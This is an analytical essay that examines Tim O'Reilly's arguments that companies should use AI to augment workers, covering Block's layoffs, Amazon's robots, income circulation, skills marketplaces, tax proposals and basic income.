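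The talk also describes a project that went less smoothly. Corporate customers had asked for courses matched to the exact skills that each job requires. The company's platform holds more than 60,000 books from over 50 publishers, along with 5,000 video courses, and every author divides a subject up differently. The staff planned to have one AI model list the skills at each level, another look for gaps, and experts review the result before anyone matched it to the courses. The long schedule worried O'Reilly, and he began typing requests into ChatGPT. It listed the skills a person would need to use a certain piece of software, judged a stranger's abilities from his published code, and compared him with a job advertisement. O'Reilly told the team to use the AI's abilities rather than compete with them.

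They then built a trial app that draws up a list of skills on request and tests the user against it. The app is a clear case of AI-native design, and it also made much of the work planned for experts unnecessary. The company may have used the experts' time for something better, and O'Reilly says it was reorganizing partly because roles had to change. But rethinking a product from the beginning can remove more human work than speeding up the old process would.

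*Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, October 2026) also describes a hiring request at the company O'Reilly founded. An engineering manager said his team was overloaded and asked for another person. The chief technology officer, Andrew Odewahn, had an AI assistant study the team's work, and its analysis supported the request. Odewahn then asked it what the company's own experts would say. Its second answer, which drew on a Google book about keeping large systems running, was that another hire would make things worse and that the team should first find out why it had so much repetitive work. O'Reilly tells the story to show the value of human expertise, and the second answer may well have been the better one. But it was also advice against creating a job, even though O'Reilly wants businesses to keep people employed.

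A larger problem for O'Reilly is that a company that wants to expand can be held back by customers that are cutting staff. He told Big Think that some potential customers had said they would not need to train programmers because AI would do the programming. He thought the outlook was improving, though he has an obvious interest in that being true, and cited reports that leading AI laboratories were hiring junior programmers again because they quickly become productive with the new tools.

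Even willing customers may be slow to adopt AI. In the 2025 talk, O'Reilly said that some customers worried about AI evaluating their employees and did not want to upload confidential material. He also thought then that raw progress in language models was slowing, which would have given everyone more time to adjust. METR's measurements since then show that progress has sped up.

### Tool or worker

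Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks O'Reilly's view of AI underestimates the opportunity. *Jet Planes for the Mind* (O'Reilly, 2025) quotes at length a speech in which Huang said that the software industry had always made tools, such as Excel and web browsers, for a market worth about a trillion dollars. "But AI is not a tool," he said. "AI is work." In his examples, an AI coding assistant uses a code editor much as a programmer does, and a robotaxi contains an AI chauffeur whose tool is the car. The technology writer Ben Thompson praised the speech as an excellent statement of the view that the AI market is orders of magnitude bigger than the software market.

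A company that sells tools competes for its customers' software budgets, while a company that sells work can compete for their much larger spending on wages. Selling work does not have to mean replacing anyone, because a customer might also buy work that it could never afford before. Huang's own examples include both augmentation and replacement. He said that every software engineer at Nvidia uses the coding assistant and that it had greatly improved their productivity, whereas the AI chauffeur in the robotaxi replaces a driver.

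O'Reilly replied that software has been doing work for decades. Amazon's website searches a catalog of millions of items, calculates the tax, takes payment, and sends instructions to robots, warehouse workers and delivery drivers. He had written in 2016 that the programs at companies like Amazon were the workers and the programmers were their managers. He accepted that today's AI can handle unfamiliar situations that older software could not, but he thought a person still had to start the work, supervise it and judge the result. He also doubted that AI would take over everything ordinary software does, since new technologies usually coexist with old ones. Thirty years after Amazon started, for example, online shopping made up only about a fifth of world retail.

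Some of this is now out of date. O'Reilly wrote in November 2025 that full autonomy was some way off even in programming, but public models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. In *Human-Pilled* he concedes that the human role in setting AI to work is changing as people give agents longer tasks. He had also asked Anthropic's model Claude whether it was a worker or a tool. He was pleased when it replied that it never starts anything by itself, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence about what companies can do with it.

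His better argument is that the words used to describe AI affect how managers use it. He thinks an executive who sees AI as a worker will look for existing jobs to give it, while one who sees it as a tool will push employees to take on harder problems. Guido described a study that gives this some support. People who thought of themselves as cooks rejected a kitchen appliance advertised as cooking for them, but accepted the same appliance when it was advertised as helping them cook better. Guido therefore tells his auditors that AI will make them more dangerous auditors.

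Both advertisements were for the same appliance. The study shows that a description can change how willing people are to use a machine, but not that it changes how many people an employer needs. Guido says that in an AI-native company, AI is closer to a teammate than a tool. O'Reilly has adopted Guido's method anyway, so the choice of word seems to matter less than he suggested in 2025.

### Block

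Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, acted on the opposite view. In February 2026 he cut 40 percent of its staff, about 4,000 people. He told shareholders that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" and argued that a smaller team could now do the same work. He predicted that most companies would do something similar within a year. Block's shares rose 20 percent.

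Dorsey would probably not accept that he had only cut costs. *Building an AI-Native Organization*, a post on a personal blog, reports that he reduced management from five layers to two, called Block "intelligence-native", and gave employees a system that answers questions using the company's messages, code and documents. If that is accurate, Block has done much of what Guido recommends. A company can rebuild itself around AI and dismiss two-fifths of its staff in the same month, so being AI native cannot be the difference between O'Reilly's winners and losers.

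O'Reilly thinks the rise in Block's share price shows what the current system rewards. Investors would answer that a share price is an estimate of all a company's future profits, and that they would have valued Block lower if they expected it to lose its customers. They may be wrong, because on the day of the announcement they could see the savings but not the products that the 4,000 workers might have built.

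The most serious difficulty for O'Reilly's prediction is how long competition can take to punish a company that cuts staff. A rival that kept its staff has to develop something better, and customers have to notice it and switch, which can take years. Meanwhile, Block's managers and shareholders have already benefited from its cuts, and managers elsewhere have noticed. Even if Block eventually loses to competitors, many other companies may have copied it by then, and the people they dismissed will have had to find other work. O'Reilly can be right about which companies win in the long run and still be wrong to expect that this will protect jobs. He also wants to change the incentives that reward cuts.

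The jump in Block's share price cannot show that the cuts worked. Finding out would require comparing at least a few years of Block's sales, new products, service failures and rehiring with those of similar companies that kept their staff.

It is also hard to tell how much AI had to do with such cuts. O'Reilly cites a *Harvard Business Review* finding that companies are laying people off because of what AI might do, not what it has done. Analysts at Deutsche Bank expected "AI redundancy washing" to be common in 2026, with companies blaming AI for cuts they were making for other reasons. A company that cuts staff in the hope that AI will soon do their work may have to hire again. If a company had hired too many people, it may do well with fewer, but its success would tell us little about AI.

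### The evidence from other companies

O'Reilly's main statistical evidence comes from the consulting firm PwC, which found that a fifth of companies capture three-quarters of the economic gains from AI. The average company in that fifth therefore gained 12 times as much as the average company outside it. PwC reported that the leading companies concentrated on growth as well as productivity, and used AI to find new sources of revenue as the boundaries between industries blurred.

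PwC's finding is what one would expect if O'Reilly were right, but also if successful companies simply had more money for new projects. PwC says the leaders had strong foundations in data and governance, which well-run companies tend to have whatever they do with AI. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare companies that were alike before they adopted AI and then used it differently. PwC also makes money by advising companies on how to grow. And its finding is about economic gains, so the leaders may have brought in new revenue without hiring anyone.

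In a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organization of economists, nearly 90 percent of some 6,000 executives said that AI had made no measurable difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years. This suggests that most companies have so far gained or lost little from AI, and that Block is not typical of companies that cut staff, nor Trail of Bits of companies that expand.

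Guido thinks the survey shows that most companies are using AI badly, by handing out chatbot accounts and waiting. O'Reilly Radar compares this with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity rose in the late 1990s, and O'Reilly thinks this was because companies had learned to reorganize around computers.

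He may be right that the same will happen with AI. As it stands, though, the explanation can fit any result, because one can decide whether a company reorganized properly after seeing whether it gained from AI. A fair test would be to identify the reorganized companies first and then look at their results.

Starbucks is a more direct example of a company regretting automation. O'Reilly takes it from Imas, who describes how the coffee chain kept automating its work to become more efficient. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, decided that this was a mistake and that customers cared about handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats. The company is now hiring more baristas per store and removing some of the automation. Starbucks customers noticed the change, but people go to a café partly for the company and the service, and few of them have ever met anyone who works for their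 payments provider. Salesforce, which sells business software, has cut thousands of customer support workers and says that AI was already doing half the work. O'Reilly told Big Think that replacing people with AI does not make customer service better. It may not have to, if customers will accept the same service at a lower cost.

### Amazon's robots and workers

O'Reilly's best-known example of a company that used machines to grow is Amazon, which hired heavily while adding robots to its warehouses. Like any firm whose workers become more productive, it needed more people only while orders grew faster than output per worker.

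Suppose a company's orders grow by 20 percent a year, and robots let each worker handle 10 percent more orders each year. The company then needs about 9 percent more workers. If order growth slows to 5 percent while the robots keep improving at the same rate, it needs about 5 percent fewer, even if its attitude to its staff hasn't changed. The hiring at Amazon that O'Reilly admired was therefore evidence of fast growth, and it could not show that Amazon would keep hiring once that growth slowed. Job cuts in Amazon's offices would be a separate matter, because warehouse robots do not do office work.

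Amazon outcompeted many retailers, as O'Reilly's theory predicts, but some of the jobs it created replaced jobs at those retailers. Counting only Amazon's employees leaves out the shop assistants who lost work.

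## How the gains should be shared, and by whom

O'Reilly bases much of his case for sharing the gains from AI on how one person's lost income reduces other people's sales. A shop assistant who loses her job to an online retailer, for example, also stops buying lunch near the shop. In *AI and the Next Economy*, which O'Reilly Media published around the start of 2026, he accepts that AI may bring great discoveries and much cheaper production. But he thinks the AI companies' forecasts leave out what he calls circulation, the flow of income from production back to the people who buy the products. He asks who the customers will be if machines replace a large share of workers.

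### One company and the whole economy

A manager can accept this reasoning and still have good cause to cut staff. In a hypothetical economy of 100 equal companies, workers spend everything they earn, divided equally among the companies. If one company dismisses enough people to save $4 million a year in wages, it loses only $40,000 in sales and comes out $3.96 million ahead, while the other 99 lose $3.96 million in sales between them. If all 100 do the same, each saves $4 million in wages and loses $4 million in sales, so profits don't rise and many people are out of work. A company that alone kept its staff would still lose $3.96 million in sales, without saving anything on wages.

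O'Reilly's example of an employer who understood this is Henry Ford, who raised wages and cut hours. But even if Ford's workers had spent every extra dollar on Ford cars, the company would only have got its own money back, and it would still have had to pay to build the cars. A more likely business reason for the raise is that well-paid workers quit less often.

In the example, the owners of the 100 companies spend nothing extra. If they spent another $400 million on houses, travel or data centers, total sales would recover and the companies would keep the wage savings as profit. Rich people usually spend a smaller share of extra income than poor people do, and what they save supports sales only if somebody borrows or invests it. O'Reilly worries that profits will circulate among investors as dividends and share buybacks without paying for new equipment or training. But a buyback gives cash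 to whoever sells the shares, and that person may spend it or fund a new business. A sudden fall in wages could cause a slump, but it could also lead to an economy that keeps growing by serving company owners. O'Reilly's argument about missing customers does not rule that out.

A government could fill the gap too, by taxing the $400 million and paying it to the people who lost their jobs. They would spend it as before, and sales would recover without any company rehiring anyone. Keeping money circulating is therefore a good reason to share income widely, but not to prefer augmentation to replacement. To justify that preference, O'Reilly has to rely on the value of work itself, and in his scenario essay he quotes the International Monetary Fund on the "dignity and purpose" that work gives people.

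Gains can also reach people as lower prices, but O'Reilly doubts this will happen by itself. He imagines AI discovering a cancer vaccine that costs little to make. The manufacturer might sell it cheaply, or charge a high price to make up for lost sales of older drugs that patients no longer need. Much depends on who owns the patent, the model and the sales channels.

### Why goodwill is not enough

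In 2023, O'Reilly explained why he does not expect executives to solve this out of decency. More than 350 business and technical leaders had just signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and people were debating the "alignment problem", the question of whether a very powerful AI would share human values. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* argued that corporations already present the same problem. Human executives and directors are supposed to restrain them, but companies pay those people in stock options, which gives them "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern". A reward function is much the same as the fitness function in *WTF?*. He thought environmental and social targets had achieved little because the share price remained the main goal.

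The argument fits what happened at Block, where anyone who held stock options gained at once when the shares jumped after the layoffs. It also suggests an obvious remedy, paying executives differently, but O'Reilly does not propose how to do it. He has said more about measurement. A 2021 piece in his essay archive, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, discusses Jeff Bezos's last letter to Amazon's shareholders. Bezos had listed the value Amazon created for shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers, and O'Reilly complained that Bezos had measured it differently for each group.

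Better pay schemes would not remove all the pressure on executives, because even one on a flat salary has competitors, some of which will have cut their costs. This makes O'Reilly's requests to companies somewhat awkward, since he asks executives to do voluntarily what he says their pay discourages.

### Employers and workers

O'Reilly wants employers to pass on the gains from AI as some combination of higher pay, shorter hours, profit-sharing and retraining. But a company can use each gain only once. If its staff become 25 percent more productive, it can cut the working week from 40 hours to 32 with the same output and weekly pay, but then nothing is left for raises, lower prices or profit. Similarly, a company that puts all the time it saves into new products cannot also give its staff Fridays off, at least until the products sell. Profit-sharing best avoids this problem, because the company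 pays out only after the money has come in. He does not say how he would divide the gain, and people who have already lost their jobs get no share of it.

O'Reilly advises workers to band together, as the screenwriters did. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, bars studios from requiring it, and protects writers' pay and credit when a script draws on AI-generated text. A writer who works faster with AI can therefore keep some of the benefit. O'Reilly likes this approach because the writers bargained over the gains instead of trying to ban the technology. He wants professional associations to do the same, to train beginners, and to take political positions when necessary.

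He also warns them against using their power to extract rents, which are income from controlling something scarce rather than from adding value. It is hard to say where rent extraction begins, and O'Reilly offers no test. For example, the screenwriters' contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television shows. A studio could reasonably call that a rent, while a young writer could reply that people learn the trade only by working in a writers' room.

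Bargaining also helps people who already have jobs more than people who are looking for one. In the payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, young workers fell behind mainly because companies did not hire them. O'Reilly tells workers to prefer employers that train people from entry level up, which is sensible advice but only helps those with more than one offer.

### AI companies and open markets

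O'Reilly asks AI companies to treat job losses as a problem they have to solve, not just study. He also wants them to judge their success by how widely people benefit from AI, and to commit to open interfaces, so that customers can combine products from different companies and take their data with them when they leave. His reasons come from the history of computing, in which he sees decentralized systems creating value and centralized ones capturing it. The personal computer broke IBM's hold on the industry, Microsoft then gained a similar hold, and the open internet broke Microsoft's.

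Competition of this kind would probably stop a few AI companies from keeping most of the gains. It would help workers less, because cheap, interchangeable AI first benefits the businesses that buy it, and it makes replacing people cheaper.

O'Reilly again relies mostly on companies to act voluntarily, while his former business partner John Battelle would use the law. In *Missing Mechanisms*, Battelle (2026) recalls his 2018 proposal, the Token Act, which would require every company above a certain size to let users export their data in a format that other software can read.

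### Paying people for what AI systems use

In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly complains that the AI companies' chief economists study job losses but not the mechanisms that could create new opportunities for people. He means the rules and incentives that determine who earns money from a technology, who gets credit and who can take part. The essay's title is a reply to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's conclusion that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. O'Reilly agrees with Sutton but thinks that people still have to find a role for themselves and that expertise is worth paying for.

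O'Reilly's *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, published by O'Reilly Media in March 2026, lists what an economy of AI agents still lacks. The central item is a market in "skills", which are written instructions that an agent can follow to do anything from making a Word document to managing a clinical trial. An expert would write a skill and list it in a public registry. An agent that needed it would find it there, read the price and conditions, and pay for each use. Someone would also have to check quality, for instance by certifying that a medical skill follows current guidelines. O'Reilly admits that most of this does not exist yet. His company is working out how to sell skills based on its authors' knowledge, but a wider community of experts has no way to take part, and none of the proposals for charging per use has caught on.

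O'Reilly's precedent is YouTube. When music companies demanded that it take down videos that used their songs without permission, YouTube offered to help them make money from the videos instead. The comparison is encouraging, but YouTube can match a soundtrack to a recording, whereas nobody can easily trace an AI's advice on a clinical trial to the thousands of people whose writing went into it. Charging for skills would avoid this problem because the payment would be for instructions that an agent uses now, but it would not pay anyone for what AI companies have already taken.

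AI companies have begun to pay for some published work. Publishers Weekly reported in *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* that the licensing platform Created by Humans opened in January 2025. Authors claim their books and choose what to allow, and AI companies can buy the right to train on a book or to consult it when answering a question. Microsoft has a similar marketplace for publishers, which participants discussed at a meeting that O'Reilly's nonprofit, the AI Disclosures Project, held in Italy in spring 2026. The project's account of the meeting, *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy*, also mentions its research suggesting that OpenAI trained a model on O'Reilly Media's paywalled books without permission. O'Reilly therefore has a grievance of his own, and his company would be among the first to profit from a market in expertise.

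The nonprofit is building parts of that market, and its page *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* gives the status of each. It has launched specifications for portable AI memory, so that people can switch AI providers without losing the context they have built up. The skills marketplace, which would pay authors for skills that measurably improve an agent's work, is still in progress. A registry that would choose information for agents by how much it helps them exists only as a concept note. According to Tamari's *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (2026), O'Reilly said in a keynote on December 2, 2026, that nobody yet knows what the "unit of sharing" will be in the age of AI.

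Paying experts by measured improvement is fair, but their income from it may not last. If an agent gets 60 percent of tax returns right by itself and 80 percent with an accountant's skill, that skill is worth something, but it may be worth nothing once a new model gets 80 percent right without help. If the bitter lesson holds, this will keep happening, and experts would have to keep learning things that the models have not learned. O'Reilly would say that somebody has to do that anyway. O'Reilly Media's *Betting Against the Bitter Lesson* gives his view that AI shows no sign of a will of its own, and that people therefore need incentives to keep creating and sharing knowledge.

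The market would also reward few of the people who need help. An agent can copy a good bookkeeping skill many times, so one bookkeeper may earn royalties while many others lose clients. The clerical workers whom O'Reilly worries about may have nothing to sell except their labor, and their employers may own any instructions they write at work. He cites the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who showed that people do not reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. An employee whose manager asks her to write down her job for an AI agent has a strong reason to leave something out. A rule giving her a share in what she writes would address this, but O'Reilly has not proposed one.

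### The tax shift

O'Reilly's most definite request to governments is to tax labor less and capital gains more. A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset, such as shares or a house, for more than it cost. Before the current AI boom, O'Reilly (2017) asked in *It's Time to Rewrite the Rules of Our Economy* why governments tax labor more heavily than capital when the economy is short of consumer demand. In the circulation essay he says only that "perhaps it's time to consider" the change, but he called it a solution when speaking to Big Think.

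Lower taxes on labor, one half of the proposal, would directly affect the choice between a person and a machine. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, including $7,000 in payroll tax, and software could do the job for $95,000, abolishing the tax would make the employee cheaper. But O'Reilly says the cost of running AI is falling roughly tenfold a year. After one year at that rate, the software would cost $9,500, and no payroll tax cut would make the employee cheaper. Lower labor taxes would help most where AI can do only part of the work, since employers would still need people for the rest.

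A higher capital gains tax barely affects that choice, because it falls on all capital gains alike. An investor who makes a million dollars on a company that dismissed half its staff pays the same tax as one who makes a million on a company that doubled its staff, or on an apartment building. The tax also misses some of the gains from replacing workers. A company can pay out its savings as dividends, which are not capital gains, and in the United States owners who keep their shares generally owe nothing on the increase in value until they sell.

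O'Reilly told Big Think that he would raise taxes on "extractive" capital gains, but he did not define the word. In a 2021 essay he distinguished an operating economy, where people make things and serve each other, from a betting economy, where they gamble on the prices of assets. But he thought betting was useful within reason, because it funds new products. He does not supply a rule that a tax office could use to tell extractive gains from useful ones, such as a higher rate on shares that investors hold only briefly.

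Taxing all gains makes more sense as a way to raise money, because it avoids having to work out which part of a company's profit came from replacing people, which nobody can do reliably. If the purpose is to get income circulating again, it hardly matters which investors pay. But revenue from capital gains collapses when markets fall, and O'Reilly himself thinks the stock market is overvalued. American payroll taxes fund Social Security and much of Medicare, so a government that had replaced them with a capital gains tax could run short of money in the same year that many people lost their jobs.

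He also asks governments for a shorter working week, lifelong education, benefits that people keep when they change jobs, help with moving to where the work is, more public research, and faster approval of construction and new inventions. If "capital runs wild with labor replacement", he would tax the gains and redistribute them. He gives no tax rates, budgets or hours, and no level of job losses that would trigger the tax. Workers would receive part of the gain from AI if a shorter week left their weekly pay unchanged, but he doesn't say whether it would. If pay fell with hours, they would only be sharing out the remaining work.

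### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. O'Reilly discussed the idea in *Machine money and people money* (2016), an imagined conversation with Keynes and with Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail. Keynes predicted during the Great Depression that his grandchildren's generation would no longer have to struggle for a living, and O'Reilly thought that world was still to come. Buchheit suggested two kinds of money. Machine money would buy what machines make, which keeps getting cheaper, and people money would buy what only people can provide. Everyone could receive machine money as a basic income and earn people money from one another.

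By 2026 O'Reilly sounded less hopeful. In *The AI economy's missing plumbing*, a shorter version of the circulation essay, he dismissed "vague handwaving" about a basic income that AI companies would fund out of generosity. He is right to doubt that they would. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost around $3.1 trillion a year, several times the annual sales of any company in the world. If AI markets become as competitive as he wants, the companies will also have smaller profits to give away. But his objection is to voluntary funding, and it leaves open whether he would support a basic income funded by taxes.

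In the same sentence he dismissed hopes that new jobs will appear. But a few months later, in the scenario essay, he took comfort from research by the economist David Autor, who found that 60 percent of Americans work in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. O'Reilly saw no reason AI should be different, unless companies use it only for efficiency.

Albert Wenger, who doubts that growth must create jobs, puts a basic income at the center of his book *The World After Capital*. In *BIG and BOT Policy Proposals*, a talk on his website, Continuations, he argues that it would let people leave an abusive employer or partner. He would fund it by taxing high earners and corporations and by ending food stamps and other programs for people on low incomes. His plan improves on O'Reilly's by giving workers some bargaining power even if they have no union and by reaching people whom no company ever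 hired. It would also support work that the market pays badly for. Wenger points out on Continuations that teaching and nursing pay poorly and that making music or cleaning up the environment often pays nothing.

A basic income has drawbacks that Wenger passes over too quickly. A poor family that now receives several kinds of help could end up with less. Landlords might also take much of the money. Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment* explains that when the supply of something cannot grow, higher incomes may just raise its price. That risk is real in cities that build few homes, and the faster building approvals O'Reilly asks for would reduce it. The higher wages he wants carry the same risk.

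Wenger's book also proposes giving people the right to have software act for them when they deal with large platforms. A driver's software could compare offers from several ride-hailing companies and accept the best one. This goes further than O'Reilly's request for open interfaces, because the driver would have a right to use such software.

### Steering the technology

Taxes and transfers share out the gains after companies have decided how to use AI. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes intervening earlier by steering the technology itself toward tools that make human skills more valuable. Autor (2024) gave the reasoning in an earlier essay. Computers made information easy to get, which increased the power and pay of people with degrees, and they automated many middle-skill office and factory jobs.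 He thinks AI could reverse this by letting more workers do expert tasks, as O'Reilly's nurse practitioner does with AI diagnostic tools.

O'Reilly gives entrepreneurs similar advice but leaves the decision to them. A steering policy would require someone to judge in advance which tools will help workers, and Tadepalli argued that this depends on demand as well as on the tool. His objection is weaker for public schools and hospitals, because a government that buys software to help nurses see more patients can also decide how many nurses to employ.
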